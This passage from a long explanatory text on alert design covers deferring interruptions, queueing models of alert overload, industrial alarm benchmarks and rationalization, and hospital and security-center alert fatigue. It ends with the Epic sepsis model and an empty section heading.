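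Now a second message arrives, and telling the operator about it immediately is worth 2. It would not justify an interruption on its own either. But one alert can cover both messages, and the longer text raises the interruption cost only from 5.9 to 6.5. Together the messages are worth 7, so the system should send both.

This sum is correct only if the messages are independent. If the second one partly repeats the first and adds only 1 unit of value, the total is 6 and the system should keep waiting. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values can overestimate the benefit of a bundle, because consecutive messages often concern the same subject. A bundle can also hide an urgent item among routine ones, so the most urgent item should come first.

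Researchers have estimated the costs of interruption and delay by asking users how much they would pay to avoid an alert in a given situation or a longer delay in seeing a message. These estimates are rough, and they leave out harm to third parties, such as the patient whose drug a nurse is preparing.

### Bounded deferral

The example compares only alerting now with leaving the operator to look in 10 minutes. A third option is to alert as soon as the operator is free. Suppose the operator is certainly focused now but will be free in 2 minutes on average. The expected loss is 8 for alerting now and 5 for not alerting. Alerting when the operator becomes free has an expected loss of 2 × 0.5 = 1 from the delay and 1 from the interruption, or 2 in total.

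The risk is that the operator stays busy for a long time. Bounded deferral therefore sets a limit: the system holds the alert until the operator is free, but delivers it anyway when the limit is reached. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, calculate the best limit by adding up the expected cost of delay and the expected cost of interrupting an operator who is still busy at the limit. In their model, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

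loss per minute < rate at which the operator becomes free × extra cost of interrupting a busy operator

In the example, the operator becomes free at a rate of 0.5 per minute, and interrupting while the operator is busy adds 8 − 1 = 7 units of loss. Waiting is worthwhile while the delay loses less than 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 units per minute, and here it loses only 0.5.

The system should limit how long it waits for the operator to be free only if one or both sides of the inequality change over time. Otherwise, it should either alert immediately or wait as long as necessary. For example, the loss might be 0.5 per minute for the first five minutes and 6 per minute after that, because a deadline is approaching. The system should then wait for up to five minutes, for an expected total loss of about 2.5, compared with about 2.9 for waiting without a limit and 8 for alerting immediately.

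The operator's chance of becoming free can also fall over time, since someone who has already been busy for 20 minutes may be in a long meeting. If waiting loses a steady 0.5 per minute, the system should stop waiting once that chance drops below 0.5/7, or about 7% per minute.

Office workers' busy periods seem to be short. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) analyzed 4,803 busy periods from 113 Microsoft employees, who had defined "busy" with rules about which program they were using and whether there was a conversation in the office. The periods lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

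The study suggests that alerts would typically wait less than these figures indicate, because they can arrive partway through a busy period. But an alert that arrives at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long busy period than in a short one. The average wait is

average wait = (mean² + standard deviation²) / (2 × mean)

which gives about 53 seconds, longer than the average busy period. That is still a short delay for most email, but a designer who simply halved the average would expect 22 seconds.

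Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani also applied bounded deferral to a week of two employees' email. If the system had alerted them to every message, one would have received 20 alerts while busy and the other 80. With a four-minute limit on the delay, those numbers would have fallen to 4 and 0. These figures were calculated from activity logs, so they don't show whether the two people would have worked better or missed anything. The definition of "busy" is also weak, because someone who briefly switches to another program may count as free while still thinking about the first task.

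### Task breaks, warnings and negotiation

A system that knows the steps of a task can wait for a natural break, such as the moment after a nurse has given a drug and recorded it. People in offices also tend to reach a logical stopping point before they attend to an interruption, according to research cited in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003). Under the memory model, waiting should help because a person who has just finished a step has less to remember. The tank experiments triggered each interruption with one of the participant's own mouse clicks, to catch people in the middle of carrying out an intention, so their results are probably closer to the worst case than to the average.

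If the system can't wait for a break, it can warn the operator a few seconds before interrupting. Trafton and colleagues tested this with 17 people doing the tank task. Eight of them saw a flashing pair of eyes 8 seconds before each interruption and used the time to prepare, for example by saying aloud what they would do next. In the first session, those eight resumed the task about 4 seconds sooner than the people who got no warning. By the second session, the difference was no longer significant, because the others had learned to resume faster.

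The warning also froze the tank task for 8 seconds, so it took more time than it saved. Trafton and colleagues expected a warning of one or two seconds to work equally well, but the later experiments with 96 students give some reason for doubt. Leaving the task visible during the warning helped those students resume sooner when the warning lasted 8 seconds, but made no difference when it lasted 2 or 4. A warning that lets the operator keep working would take less time away from the task. The system can also leave the cursor and the active window where they were, which the researchers deliberately did not do in these experiments.

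A third approach is to let the operator negotiate the time, for example with a small icon to open when ready. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) tested this and three other methods while people played a demanding computer game. The computer interrupted them immediately, let them choose when to accept the interruption, waited until their workload seemed low, or interrupted at fixed times. Negotiation worked best overall. But people who could postpone the interrupting task did not always get to it promptly, so immediate interruption was better when small differences in timing mattered.

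Negotiation is therefore a good default for alerts that can wait, but an operator who postpones an alert may forget it. The system should use bounded deferral to bring the alert back after a set time. The offer to negotiate is also a small interruption. If it requires a response within seconds, it may cause the same errors as the alert it was supposed to delay.

### Predicting availability

Most of these methods need an estimate of whether the operator is free. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel estimated how likely the operator was to be in each of about a dozen states, such as writing, browsing documents, meeting someone or traveling. They used a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence into probabilities. The evidence included the operator's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the office, the program in use, and mouse and keyboard activity.

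*ErgoAssist* (Gomasta, Chhaglani and colleagues, 2026) combined a head tracker that detects poor posture with a headband that records the brain's electrical signals (EEG). One version gave an alert whenever poor posture lasted long enough. The second also waited until the EEG suggested a low mental load, unless the poor posture had continued for 30 seconds. The second version uses bounded deferral, except that it drops the alert if the person sits up in the meantime.

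Thirteen people did a three-minute arithmetic task with each version. The total number of alerts fell from 125 in the ordinary version to 23 in the timed one, and participants did better on the arithmetic and rated the system as more usable. In a closer analysis of five participants, the share of alerts followed by better posture rose from an average of 62% to 100%. One person corrected their posture after only 1 of 14 ordinary alerts but after all 7 timed ones.

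But the five participants corrected their posture only 11 times with the timed version, compared with 27 times with the simple one. One of them, who had received six simple alerts, received no timed ones. The response rate per alert is therefore a poor measure of success on its own, because a system can raise it by withholding alerts that would have helped. A missed correction does little harm when the problem is posture, but it could be fatal when the problem is a patient's breathing.

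The experiment also can't separate the effect of better timing from the effect of fewer alerts. People may have responded more reliably simply because alerts were rarer. A fairer comparison would include a version that gave equally few alerts at random moments. One participant received two timed alerts, both triggered by the 30-second limit rather than a detected lull, and corrected their posture both times.

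It is also unclear what the EEG was detecting. The model distinguished rest from mental work with 90% accuracy in people whose data it had not been trained on, but accuracy fell to 66% when it also had to tell two kinds of task apart. In the test, everyone was supposed to be calculating throughout, so a reading of "rest" may have been a short pause or a mistake.

### When waiting is unsafe

A system can defer an alert only while enough lead time remains for someone to respond. If a patient needs help within five minutes and a nurse takes three minutes to arrive, the system can wait at most two minutes, and less if either estimate is uncertain. Before the Washington midair collision, waiting for the controller to finish his other radio exchange would have used some of the remaining 26 seconds.

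Deferral is also dangerous if the operator is busy because of the problem the alert concerns. Several alarms, rapid typing and loud conversation can be signs of an emergency as well as a high workload. A system that holds back alerts at such times could withhold the reading that explains what is going wrong. It should therefore defer alerts about unrelated, less urgent matters and let related ones through.

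Holding an alert falsely reassures operators who take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. A small, silent marker on the screen can show that an alert is waiting. Before delivering a held alert, the system should check the data again, because the condition may have cleared or become much worse.

### Errors in the estimates

The rule can also fail because its inputs are wrong. In the email example, the system should wait only if the probability that the operator is focused is above 57%. If it estimates 70% and the true figure is 40%, it will wait at a cost of 5 when interrupting would have cost 3.8, which is a small loss. Errors about attention matter more when the cost of interrupting varies widely. For example, a motion sensor might classify a nurse standing still at the medicine cart as idle when an interruption would be most harmful.

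Misjudging urgency can do much more harm. Suppose a few messages are urgent and lose 20 units per minute of delay instead of 0.5. Delaying an urgent message by 10 minutes then loses 200 units. The expected loss from waiting exceeds the 5.9 units lost by interrupting once the probability that a message is urgent reaches about 0.5%. A system that only labels each message "routine" or "urgent" would ignore that risk, so the system should use the probabilities, although probabilities this low are hard to check.

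The email classifier built by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel seems to have ranked messages well. In one test, its urgency scores had a correlation of 0.9 with one researcher's ratings of 200 messages. But the researchers trained a classifier of this kind on about 1,500 messages, roughly half of them high priority. If high-priority messages are rarer in a real inbox, its probabilities need a base-rate correction, like those of any detector trained on balanced data, or the system will interrupt far too often.

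The time until the operator would look anyway can also change, because people who trust the alerts may check for messages less often. If they check every 30 minutes instead of every 10, the same message loses 15 units instead of 5, and an alert that was not worth sending becomes necessary. Designers should therefore measure how often operators check both before and after the system goes into use.

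## Limiting the total number of alerts

Alerting rules that are each acceptable alone can together produce more alerts than one operator can handle, which delays the response to urgent alerts too. Designers can overlook this because they usually judge each rule separately, by the events it catches and the false alerts it gives.

### How alerts queue up

Take an operator who needs 4 minutes on average to handle an alert and deals with alerts one at a time, in order of arrival. This operator could handle 15 an hour if they came at perfectly regular intervals and each took exactly 4 minutes. Alerts that arrive at random sometimes come in bursts, so some have to wait. If handling times also vary randomly (many short ones and a few long ones, following an exponential distribution), the long-run average wait is

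average wait = handling time × share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy)

| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 2.7 minutes | 9% |
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes | 29% |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 49% |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 79% |

If each alert takes an average of four minutes to handle, an operator who receives 12 an hour has 12 spare minutes in that hour to catch up after a burst. At 14 an hour, the operator has only 4 spare minutes, and the average wait more than triples even though the load has grown by only a sixth. At 15 or more, the operator has no spare time and the backlog tends to keep growing.

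If each rule produces 2 alerts an hour, alerts wait 37 seconds on average with one rule in use, 16 minutes with six, and 56 minutes with seven. The designer of the seventh rule may consider only its own two alerts, but the rule also makes each of the other 12 wait 40 minutes longer. If every minute of waiting does 0.1 units of harm, each of the seventh rule's alerts must be worth about 30 units to justify the waiting it adds. If the operator otherwise received 4 alerts an hour, each would have to be worth only about half a unit.

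The model overestimates some of these waits. At 14 alerts an hour, a queue that is empty at the start of a shift would take days to reach the long-run average. Waits would also be half as long if every alert took exactly 4 minutes. Real operators don't leave alerts waiting for an hour. They hurry, or dismiss alerts that look familiar, so an overload may cause careless responses instead of delays.

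### Benchmarks for process plants

In oil refineries, chemical plants and similar facilities, the number of alerts grew when control rooms became digital. Until the 1970s, according to ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), each alert took up panel space and engineering time, so somebody had to justify it. On a modern system, an engineer can add one with a click. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alerts in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

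Three documents set benchmarks for the industry: EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users in England; ISA-18.2, an American standard; and IEC 62682, an international one. The table combines summaries from ABB and from *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide by the Safety Centre of IChemE, a chemical engineers' institution.

| Measure, per operator | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
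|---|---|---|
| Average in normal operation | About 1 per 10 minutes | Less than 1 per 10 minutes |
| First 10 minutes of an upset | About 10 at most | Fewer than 10 |
| Alerts active for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |
| Low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15% and 5% | 80%, 15% and 5% |

IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) are newer editions of two of these documents, so a plant should check its targets against them.

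The IChemE Safety Centre explains the first benchmark by assuming that an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alert, correct the problem and see the process recover. If the operator were busy for all ten minutes, 6 alerts an hour would leave no spare time, and with random arrivals the queue would keep growing. The benchmark is workable only if the operator can start on something else while the process recovers. If each alert takes 4 minutes of work, for example, 6 alerts an hour keep the operator busy 40% of the time. A plant where alerts take longer needs a lower limit, and the Centre says that smaller plants and other industries may have to adjust its figures.

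The guides also differ on how many alerts are too many. A table from the control-system supplier Emerson sets a target of fewer than 12 alerts an hour and calls for action above 18. The IChemE Safety Centre rates 12 an hour as sub-optimal and anything higher as poor. At 4 minutes per alert, an operator could not keep up with 18 an hour, which would take 72 minutes to handle.

An hourly average can hide the worst periods. One plant described in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering averaged 16.5 alerts an hour, just under the action limit, but had significant periods when the load was unacceptable. Plants therefore also measure alarm floods, in which alerts arrive faster than the operator can manage them. By the usual definition, a flood begins when more than 10 alerts arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below 5 in ten minutes. The gap between the two levels works like a dead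 band.

If 30 alerts arrive in ten minutes and each takes 4 minutes to handle, the operator deals with two or three of them and is left with almost two hours of work. According to Chemical Engineering, an operator can possibly manage 10 alerts in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alerts are simple.

Under ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, a plant should spend less than 1% of the time in an alarm flood. That still allows about seven hours a month, probably when the operator needs the alerts most. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alerts while a plant is stable, and that most alert systems fail during upsets.

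### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire. Staff kept one unit running, a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's safety regulator, describes the next five hours. The outlet valve on one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid filled the vessel and overflowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not cope with it. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

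HSE concluded that an excessive number of alerts had made the operators' response less effective. The screens also gave no overview of the process, which would have made it harder to see that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. But HSE lists other causes, including poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The accident is good evidence that a flood of alerts can hinder operators in an emergency, but it can't show whether fewer alerts would have prevented the explosion.

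### Reviewing the alerts one by one

The industry's main remedy is alarm rationalization, in which a team reviews each alert, decides whether it should exist and records the reason. The team needs several kinds of expert and should consult the operators.

Limiting the total number of alerts starts with writing down what the operator is supposed to do when each one comes on. IEC 62682 defines an alert as requiring "a timely response". ABB gives "pump stopped" and "valve closed" as examples of normal events that should not be alerts. A plant can show them on a display or log them instead.

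An alert must also come early enough for the operator to act, a condition listed in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. Suppose a tank overflows at 10 meters, the level rises 2 centimeters a minute, and the operator needs 15 minutes to find and close the right valve. The alert has to come on at 9.7 meters. If alerts wait 16 minutes in a queue, it has to come on at about 9.4 meters. The level will reach that lower limit more often, which makes the queue longer. Removing useless alerts elsewhere in the plant therefore gives the operator more time to keep this tank from overflowing.

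Next the team sets each alert's priority, based on how serious the consequences are and how long the operator has to respond. High priority is useful only if few alerts have it. Suppose the operator of the queue with 14 alerts an hour always takes the highest-priority waiting alert next. With the recommended split of 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low priority, the average waits are 4, 5 and 69 minutes respectively. If the team gave 80% of the alerts high priority, those alerts would wait 15 minutes on average. Priorities don't shorten the average wait across all alerts, which is 56 minutes in both cases.

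There is less experimental evidence for alert priorities than one might expect. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, with or without colors showing each alert's priority. People who had priorities and paper procedures rated the support from the procedures slightly higher than other groups did. The researchers left the effect on performance for a later analysis.

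The third step is to suppress alerts that follow from another one. When a compressor stops, the flow, pressure and temperature downstream may all leave their normal ranges, and a system without suppression might give a dozen alerts for one problem. The IChemE Safety Centre lists this as a common fault of plants without clear principles, where causes and effects appear with similar priority. A related method, state-based alarming, changes which alerts are active depending on the state of the plant, so that a unit under maintenance doesn't trigger a low-flow alert. According to the consultancy exida, US investigators cited the lack of rationalization and state-based alarming as contributing factors in a 2018 gas well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers.

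Suppressing alerts is risky because it depends on knowing the state of the plant. At Milford Haven, the control system had the wrong position for a crucial valve, and a suppression rule that relied on that position could have hidden important alerts. Low flow after a compressor stops may also come from a leak. It is safer to suppress alerts only for an event's expected consequences, for a limited time, and to alert the operator if one of those consequences doesn't appear.

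Finally, the team looks for "bad actors", alerts that repeat often and unnecessarily. Many can be fixed with just a dead band, a delay or a new sensor. If two faulty sensors cause 4 of an operator's 14 alerts an hour, repairing them cuts the average wait from 56 minutes to 8. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants begin with this step because it takes little effort. But if the priorities are badly out of proportion, the team should review the whole list, since changing priorities one alert at a time can make things worse.

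A plant can test the proposed changes by replaying the alerts of the past month or year and counting how many would remain. The replay should include past incidents and near misses, to check that the new settings would still have given the alerts that mattered.

ABB reports that a review led by its own consultants cut alerts at a gas plant in Egypt from 400 to 8 per ten minutes, and that shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. Shutdowns are a useful outcome to measure, but ABB sells this service and does not say how many events the reduced system missed. Plants may also hire consultants after an unusually bad year, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway. If 8 alerts per ten minutes is the average, it is still several times the benchmark.

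### Alerts and overrides in hospitals

Hospital monitors can produce alerts at rates far above the industrial benchmarks. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2012 review by Cvach that reported up to 350 alerts per bed per day in intensive care, or about one every four minutes. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would receive 29 an hour. If each alert took 4 minutes to handle, responding to them all would take nearly two nurses.

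Burdick and colleagues (2023), also cited by Conklin and colleagues, put the share of invalid alerts at 85% to 99.4%. At 350 alerts per bed per day, that would leave 2 to 52 valid ones. The range is so wide that a ward has to count its own valid alerts. Some of the spread probably comes from different definitions of "invalid". Because one figure is a count of alerts and the other is the share that are invalid, they can't show whether the problem has grown since 2012.

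Doctors also receive alerts when they prescribe, for example about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. They can usually override these alerts. Hospitals often treat a high override rate as a sign of alarm fatigue, but doctors also override nuisance alerts.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians. Only one defined alarm fatigue in a measurable way, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy, which doesn't measure how the alerts affected the doctors. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

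Ray and colleagues illustrate the difference with a study of outpatient prescribing. Drug interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but were not the alerts doctors overrode most often. If the doctors had been tired of alerts in general, they would probably have overridden all types at similar rates. They may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. In that case, showing these alerts less often would be the wrong remedy and could hide dangerous combinations. Showing the severity more clearly might be better.

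Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue by a significant and lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. An invented example shows what the override rate can miss. In January, doctors receive 200 alerts, 40 of which call for a change to the prescription. The other rows show two possible results in June.

| | Necessary alerts accepted | Unnecessary alerts overridden | Override rate | Appropriate responses |
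|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 36 of 40 | 144 of 160 | 74% | 90% |
| June, doctors less attentive | 24 of 40 | 132 of 160 | 74% | 78% |
| June, half the unnecessary alerts removed | 36 of 40 | 72 of 80 | 63% | 90% |

In the second row, the doctors have become much worse at telling the alerts apart, but the override rate hasn't changed. In the third row, the override rate has dropped by 11 percentage points, although the doctors respond exactly as before. A hospital that tracked only overrides would miss the fatigue in the second row and wrongly report that it had been fixed in the third.

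Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed measure has not been tested. It will be laborious to use because somebody has to judge each response against clinical criteria. It also needs a baseline from before alert fatigue set in, which a hospital that has used its system for ten years may not have. Unnecessary alerts usually outnumber necessary ones, so the combined figure can look good even when doctors ignore the alerts that matter. Researchers should therefore report the two groups separately.

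### Filtering alerts in computer security

Companies watch their networks from security operations centers, where analysts sort through alerts from many detection tools. Conklin and colleagues quote a 2023 survey by the security vendor Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites independent data from one large organization, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

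Many researchers have therefore trained software to sort alerts before analysts see them. A filter removes those that are probably harmless, and a triage model ranks the rest. The software commonly learns from analysts' past decisions, using features such as the type of alert, its source and the importance of the computer involved. The filter can then repeat the analysts' mistakes. If tired analysts dismissed real attacks, it will learn to dismiss similar ones.

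The survey by Ndichu and colleagues, published in May 2026, covers 87 core studies, but only 9 of them used real alerts or took place in working security centers. Six of the nine were peer-reviewed tests of a system, and Ndichu or colleagues were coauthors of four of those six. They disclose this and had other coauthors grade the studies. The survey gives no figure for the improvement in one of the two independent tests, which evaluated a method for managing the alert queue.

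DeepCASE, which van Ede and colleagues published in 2022, groups alerts that were preceded by similar events. An analyst then judges a whole group at once. On data from a real company, this reduced the analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases.

If the 0.001% error rate is a share of all alerts, and only 0.01% of alerts are real attacks, DeepCASE could have missed as many as one attack in ten. The figure doesn't prove that it missed that many, but when attacks are this rare, a filter's errors have to be reported as a share of the attacks.

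The table compares the results of reducing alerts. The last three rows describe systems from the survey's own authors.

| System | Reported result | Were missed events counted? |
|---|---|---|
| ABB's review of a gas plant | Alerts per 10 minutes down from 400 to 8 | No |
| DeepCASE (2022) | Workload down 91% | Yes, risk underestimated in under 0.001% of cases |
| Ban and colleagues (2021) | False-alarm rate of 0.001% for highly critical alerts | Yes, about 1 in 250 missed |
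| Ban and colleagues (2023) | False alerts down 53% | The survey gives no miss rate |
| Aminanto and colleagues (2020) | False-alarm rate down 31% | The survey gives no miss rate |

Newer studies have not settled the matter. In 2025, Jalalvand and colleagues tested a system that learns when to leave an alert to the analyst. It left 37% fewer alerts to analysts and classified critical ones more accurately. However, the analyst feedback was simulated, and Ndichu and colleagues criticize the unusual accuracy measure and undisclosed baselines. Another 2025 study followed 45 analysts who used GPT-4 at work for ten months. They mainly asked it to explain commands and edit text, and the study did not measure whether their investigations improved.

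Such assistants may still relieve the queue, because shortening the handling time helps as much as reducing the number of alerts. At 14 alerts an hour, cutting the handling time from 4 minutes to 3 would reduce the average wait from 56 minutes to 7. In a Microsoft trial with 149 novice analysts, Security Copilot made them 26% faster, but the trial was unblinded and Microsoft was testing its own product. Ndichu and colleagues point out that an assistant has to save more time than analysts spend waiting for it and checking its answers.

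### The filter's own misses

A filter can only remove alerts, so it can't find an attack that the detector missed, and it adds misses of its own. The overall hit rate is the product of the separate ones:

overall hit rate = detector's hit rate × share of real events the filter passes × share of those the operator catches

According to Ndichu and colleagues, filters in working security centers typically aim to lose fewer than 2% of real attacks. If a detector catches 90% of attacks, adding such a filter would lower that to about 88%, before counting any analyst mistakes.

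The filter can still increase the number of attacks that analysts find. Suppose a center receives 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is a real attack, and its analysts have time to check 1,000. If they picked alerts at random, they would find 10% of the attacks that the detector reports. A filter that removes 90% of the alerts and loses 2% of the attacks leaves about 1,000 alerts, so the analysts can check them all and find 98%. But if they already chose alerts well enough to find 99% of the attacks, the filter would lower that to 98%.

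A filter's misses may also be more dangerous than an analyst's. An analyst who runs out of time skips alerts more or less by chance, but a filter misses the same kind of attack every time, so an attacker who discovers the gap can use it again. Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of filters in real use seldom test defenses against this. Filters also learn local patterns, such as treating a certain computer as always harmless because it scans the network for faults. Only one of the 87 studies tested its system in more than one environment.

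Checking that a filter meets its 2% limit is also hard. To be 95% confident, a center would need about 150 real attacks without a miss, which takes five months at one attack a day. It would also have to know about the attacks the filter removed. If analysts inspected a random 100 of the 9,000 removed alerts every day, they would find a missed attack about once every 12 years. Staged attacks are a more practical test, although they cover only the methods the testers think of. The center should keep the removed alerts so it can check after a break-in whether the filter removed a warning.

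### Adjusting the limit to the operator's workload

A fixed limit on alerts assumes that the operator always has the same amount of time for them. If other work takes up half the operator's time, an alert that needs 4 minutes of attention takes about 8. At 6 alerts an hour, the average wait then rises from 2.7 minutes to 32.

Conklin and colleagues propose that the system raise its alert threshold when the operator's workload is high and handle less important alerts itself. Their example is a submarine crew member who operates the combat systems and also monitors the security of almost a thousand networked devices. The system would estimate the workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and recent maneuvers. It would lower the threshold again when outside communications are active and an attack is more likely.

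Nobody has tested this hypothesis. Conklin and colleagues worry that busy operators would come to trust the system too much, so they propose recording every hidden alert and having the operator review a sample. An attacker might also flood the display with harmless alerts to make the operator seem overloaded. The proposal excludes some signals from the workload estimate because an attacker could influence them, but it still uses the volume of alerts to judge how much the operator can handle. A safer version would show the most serious alerts at any workload.

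## Testing whether an alert does more good than harm

Even an accurate alert prevents harm only if it comes early enough, gives the operator new information, and leads to an action that works. False alarms can also cause harm, for example when they lead a doctor to treat a patient who doesn't need treatment. To find out whether an alert does more good than harm, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without it.

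### From hits to prevented harm

The hospital system in the earlier examples scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 deteriorate. This table shows what happens to those 100 patients at each step. The 84% comes from the earlier example, and the other percentages are made up for this table.

| Step | Share that passes | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The system alerts | 84% | 84 |
| The alert comes in time | 75% | 63 |
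| Staff did not already know | 50% | 31.5 |
| Staff act on the alert | 70% | 22 |
| The action prevents serious harm | 20% | 4.4 |

The system also alerts for 143 patients who would have stayed well. If staff treat 70% of them, or about 100 patients, and the unnecessary treatment seriously harms 2% of those treated, it harms 2 patients. The system then prevents about 2.4 more serious harms than it causes per 1,000 patients. If the unnecessary treatment seriously harmed more than 4.4% of those treated, the system would do more harm than good, even though its ROC curve would be the same.

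A perfect hit rate would raise the number of prevented harms from 4.4 to only 5.3, whereas the number would rise from 4.4 to 6.6 if staff learned something new 75% of the time instead of 50%.

Each percentage applies only to patients who passed the earlier steps, so averages measured separately can mislead. The patients a detector catches most easily are often the ones staff have already noticed. If staff already know about 50 of the 100 patients, and the system alerts for all 50 of those but only 34 of the others, then about 40% of its hits (34 of 84) are patients staff didn't know about, even though staff didn't know about 50% of the patients overall.

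The threshold formula can use the same figures to weigh misses against false alarms. On average, a hit prevents 0.0525 serious harms and a false alarm causes 0.014, so a miss is as bad as 3.75 false alarms. This makes the best threshold about 1.4. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to this value increases the net benefit from 2.4 to 2.8 per 1,000 patients, assuming staff respond to the same share of alerts at both settings.

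### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest test is to run the rule on stored records of cases with known outcomes. This measures the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the lead time, but it can't show how operators would respond. It can also overstate the lead time. For example, if the records list a blood test result under the time a nurse drew the blood, the rule may use the result two hours before the laboratory reported it.

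Silent running, or "shadow mode", avoids that problem. The system processes live data and logs its alerts without showing them to anyone. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that this captures the real mix of cases and the real workflow, which older data may not. A hospital can compare the time of each logged alert with the time staff first ordered a test or treatment to estimate the first three rows of the table. Silent running can't show whether staff would have acted on the alerts or whether acting would have helped. Methods vary, and according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance for silent trials in health care.

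Silent running also avoids counting patients who were helped by an alert as false alarms. Suppose 40 of 100 silent alerts concern patients who later deteriorate. If the hospital makes the alerts visible and staff prevent half of those deteriorations, the positive predictive value seems to fall from 40% to 20%. A better treatment would lower it further.

In a simulation, operators respond to staged cases. Researchers can see whether people notice and understand an alert, how quickly they act and what happens to their other work. They can also stage rare events and events that the system fails to flag. But events usually occur much more often in a simulation than in real work, and a session of a few hours can't show how people respond after six months of false alarms. A simulation also can't show whether a treatment works.

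A randomized trial assigns patients or wards by chance to visible or silent alerts. It measures the combined effect of all the steps, including unforeseen harms. The main difficulty is the number of patients required. Suppose that without the alert, 60 of the 1,000 patients would come to serious harm, including 50 of the 227 for whom the system alerts. Preventing 2.4 harms lowers the rate in that group from about 22% to 21%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need roughly 24,000 patients with alerts in each group. It would still test only one version of the system in one setting, and it would not show which step had failed unless the researchers also measured the intermediate steps.

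Monitoring after release can detect changes in the patients, the software or the staff's response, but without a comparison group it can't separate the effect of the alert from the effects of other changes. Override and acceptance rates don't show whether the alert helps, since an override may be correct and an accepted alert may lead to a useless treatment. If the benefit is unknown, the hospital could silence a random share of the alerts and compare outcomes.

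### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software that predicts it. Most studies of this software test only its accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that just 3 of 11 studies also measured clinical outcomes.

The best-known example is the sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Independent researchers tested it in 2021 and found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76–0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical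 Decision Support* combined three independent studies and got 0.65.

Those figures describe the old model. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82–0.92 for the new version and 0.65–0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one.

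The new version is also more likely to tell doctors something they don't know. The old one used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. When the new version correctly predicted sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, depending on the health system.

However, the 60% hit rate excludes patients who already had sepsis in the first hour, because the new model is unreliable during that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases.

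The alert load is also still high. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, and one in every 21 to 35 scores above the threshold is followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeated alerts for 8 hours substantially reduces the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones are still false.

The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, which makes a false alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version replaced the old one.

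Their study was not designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organizations still had the old one.

### The kidney-injury trial

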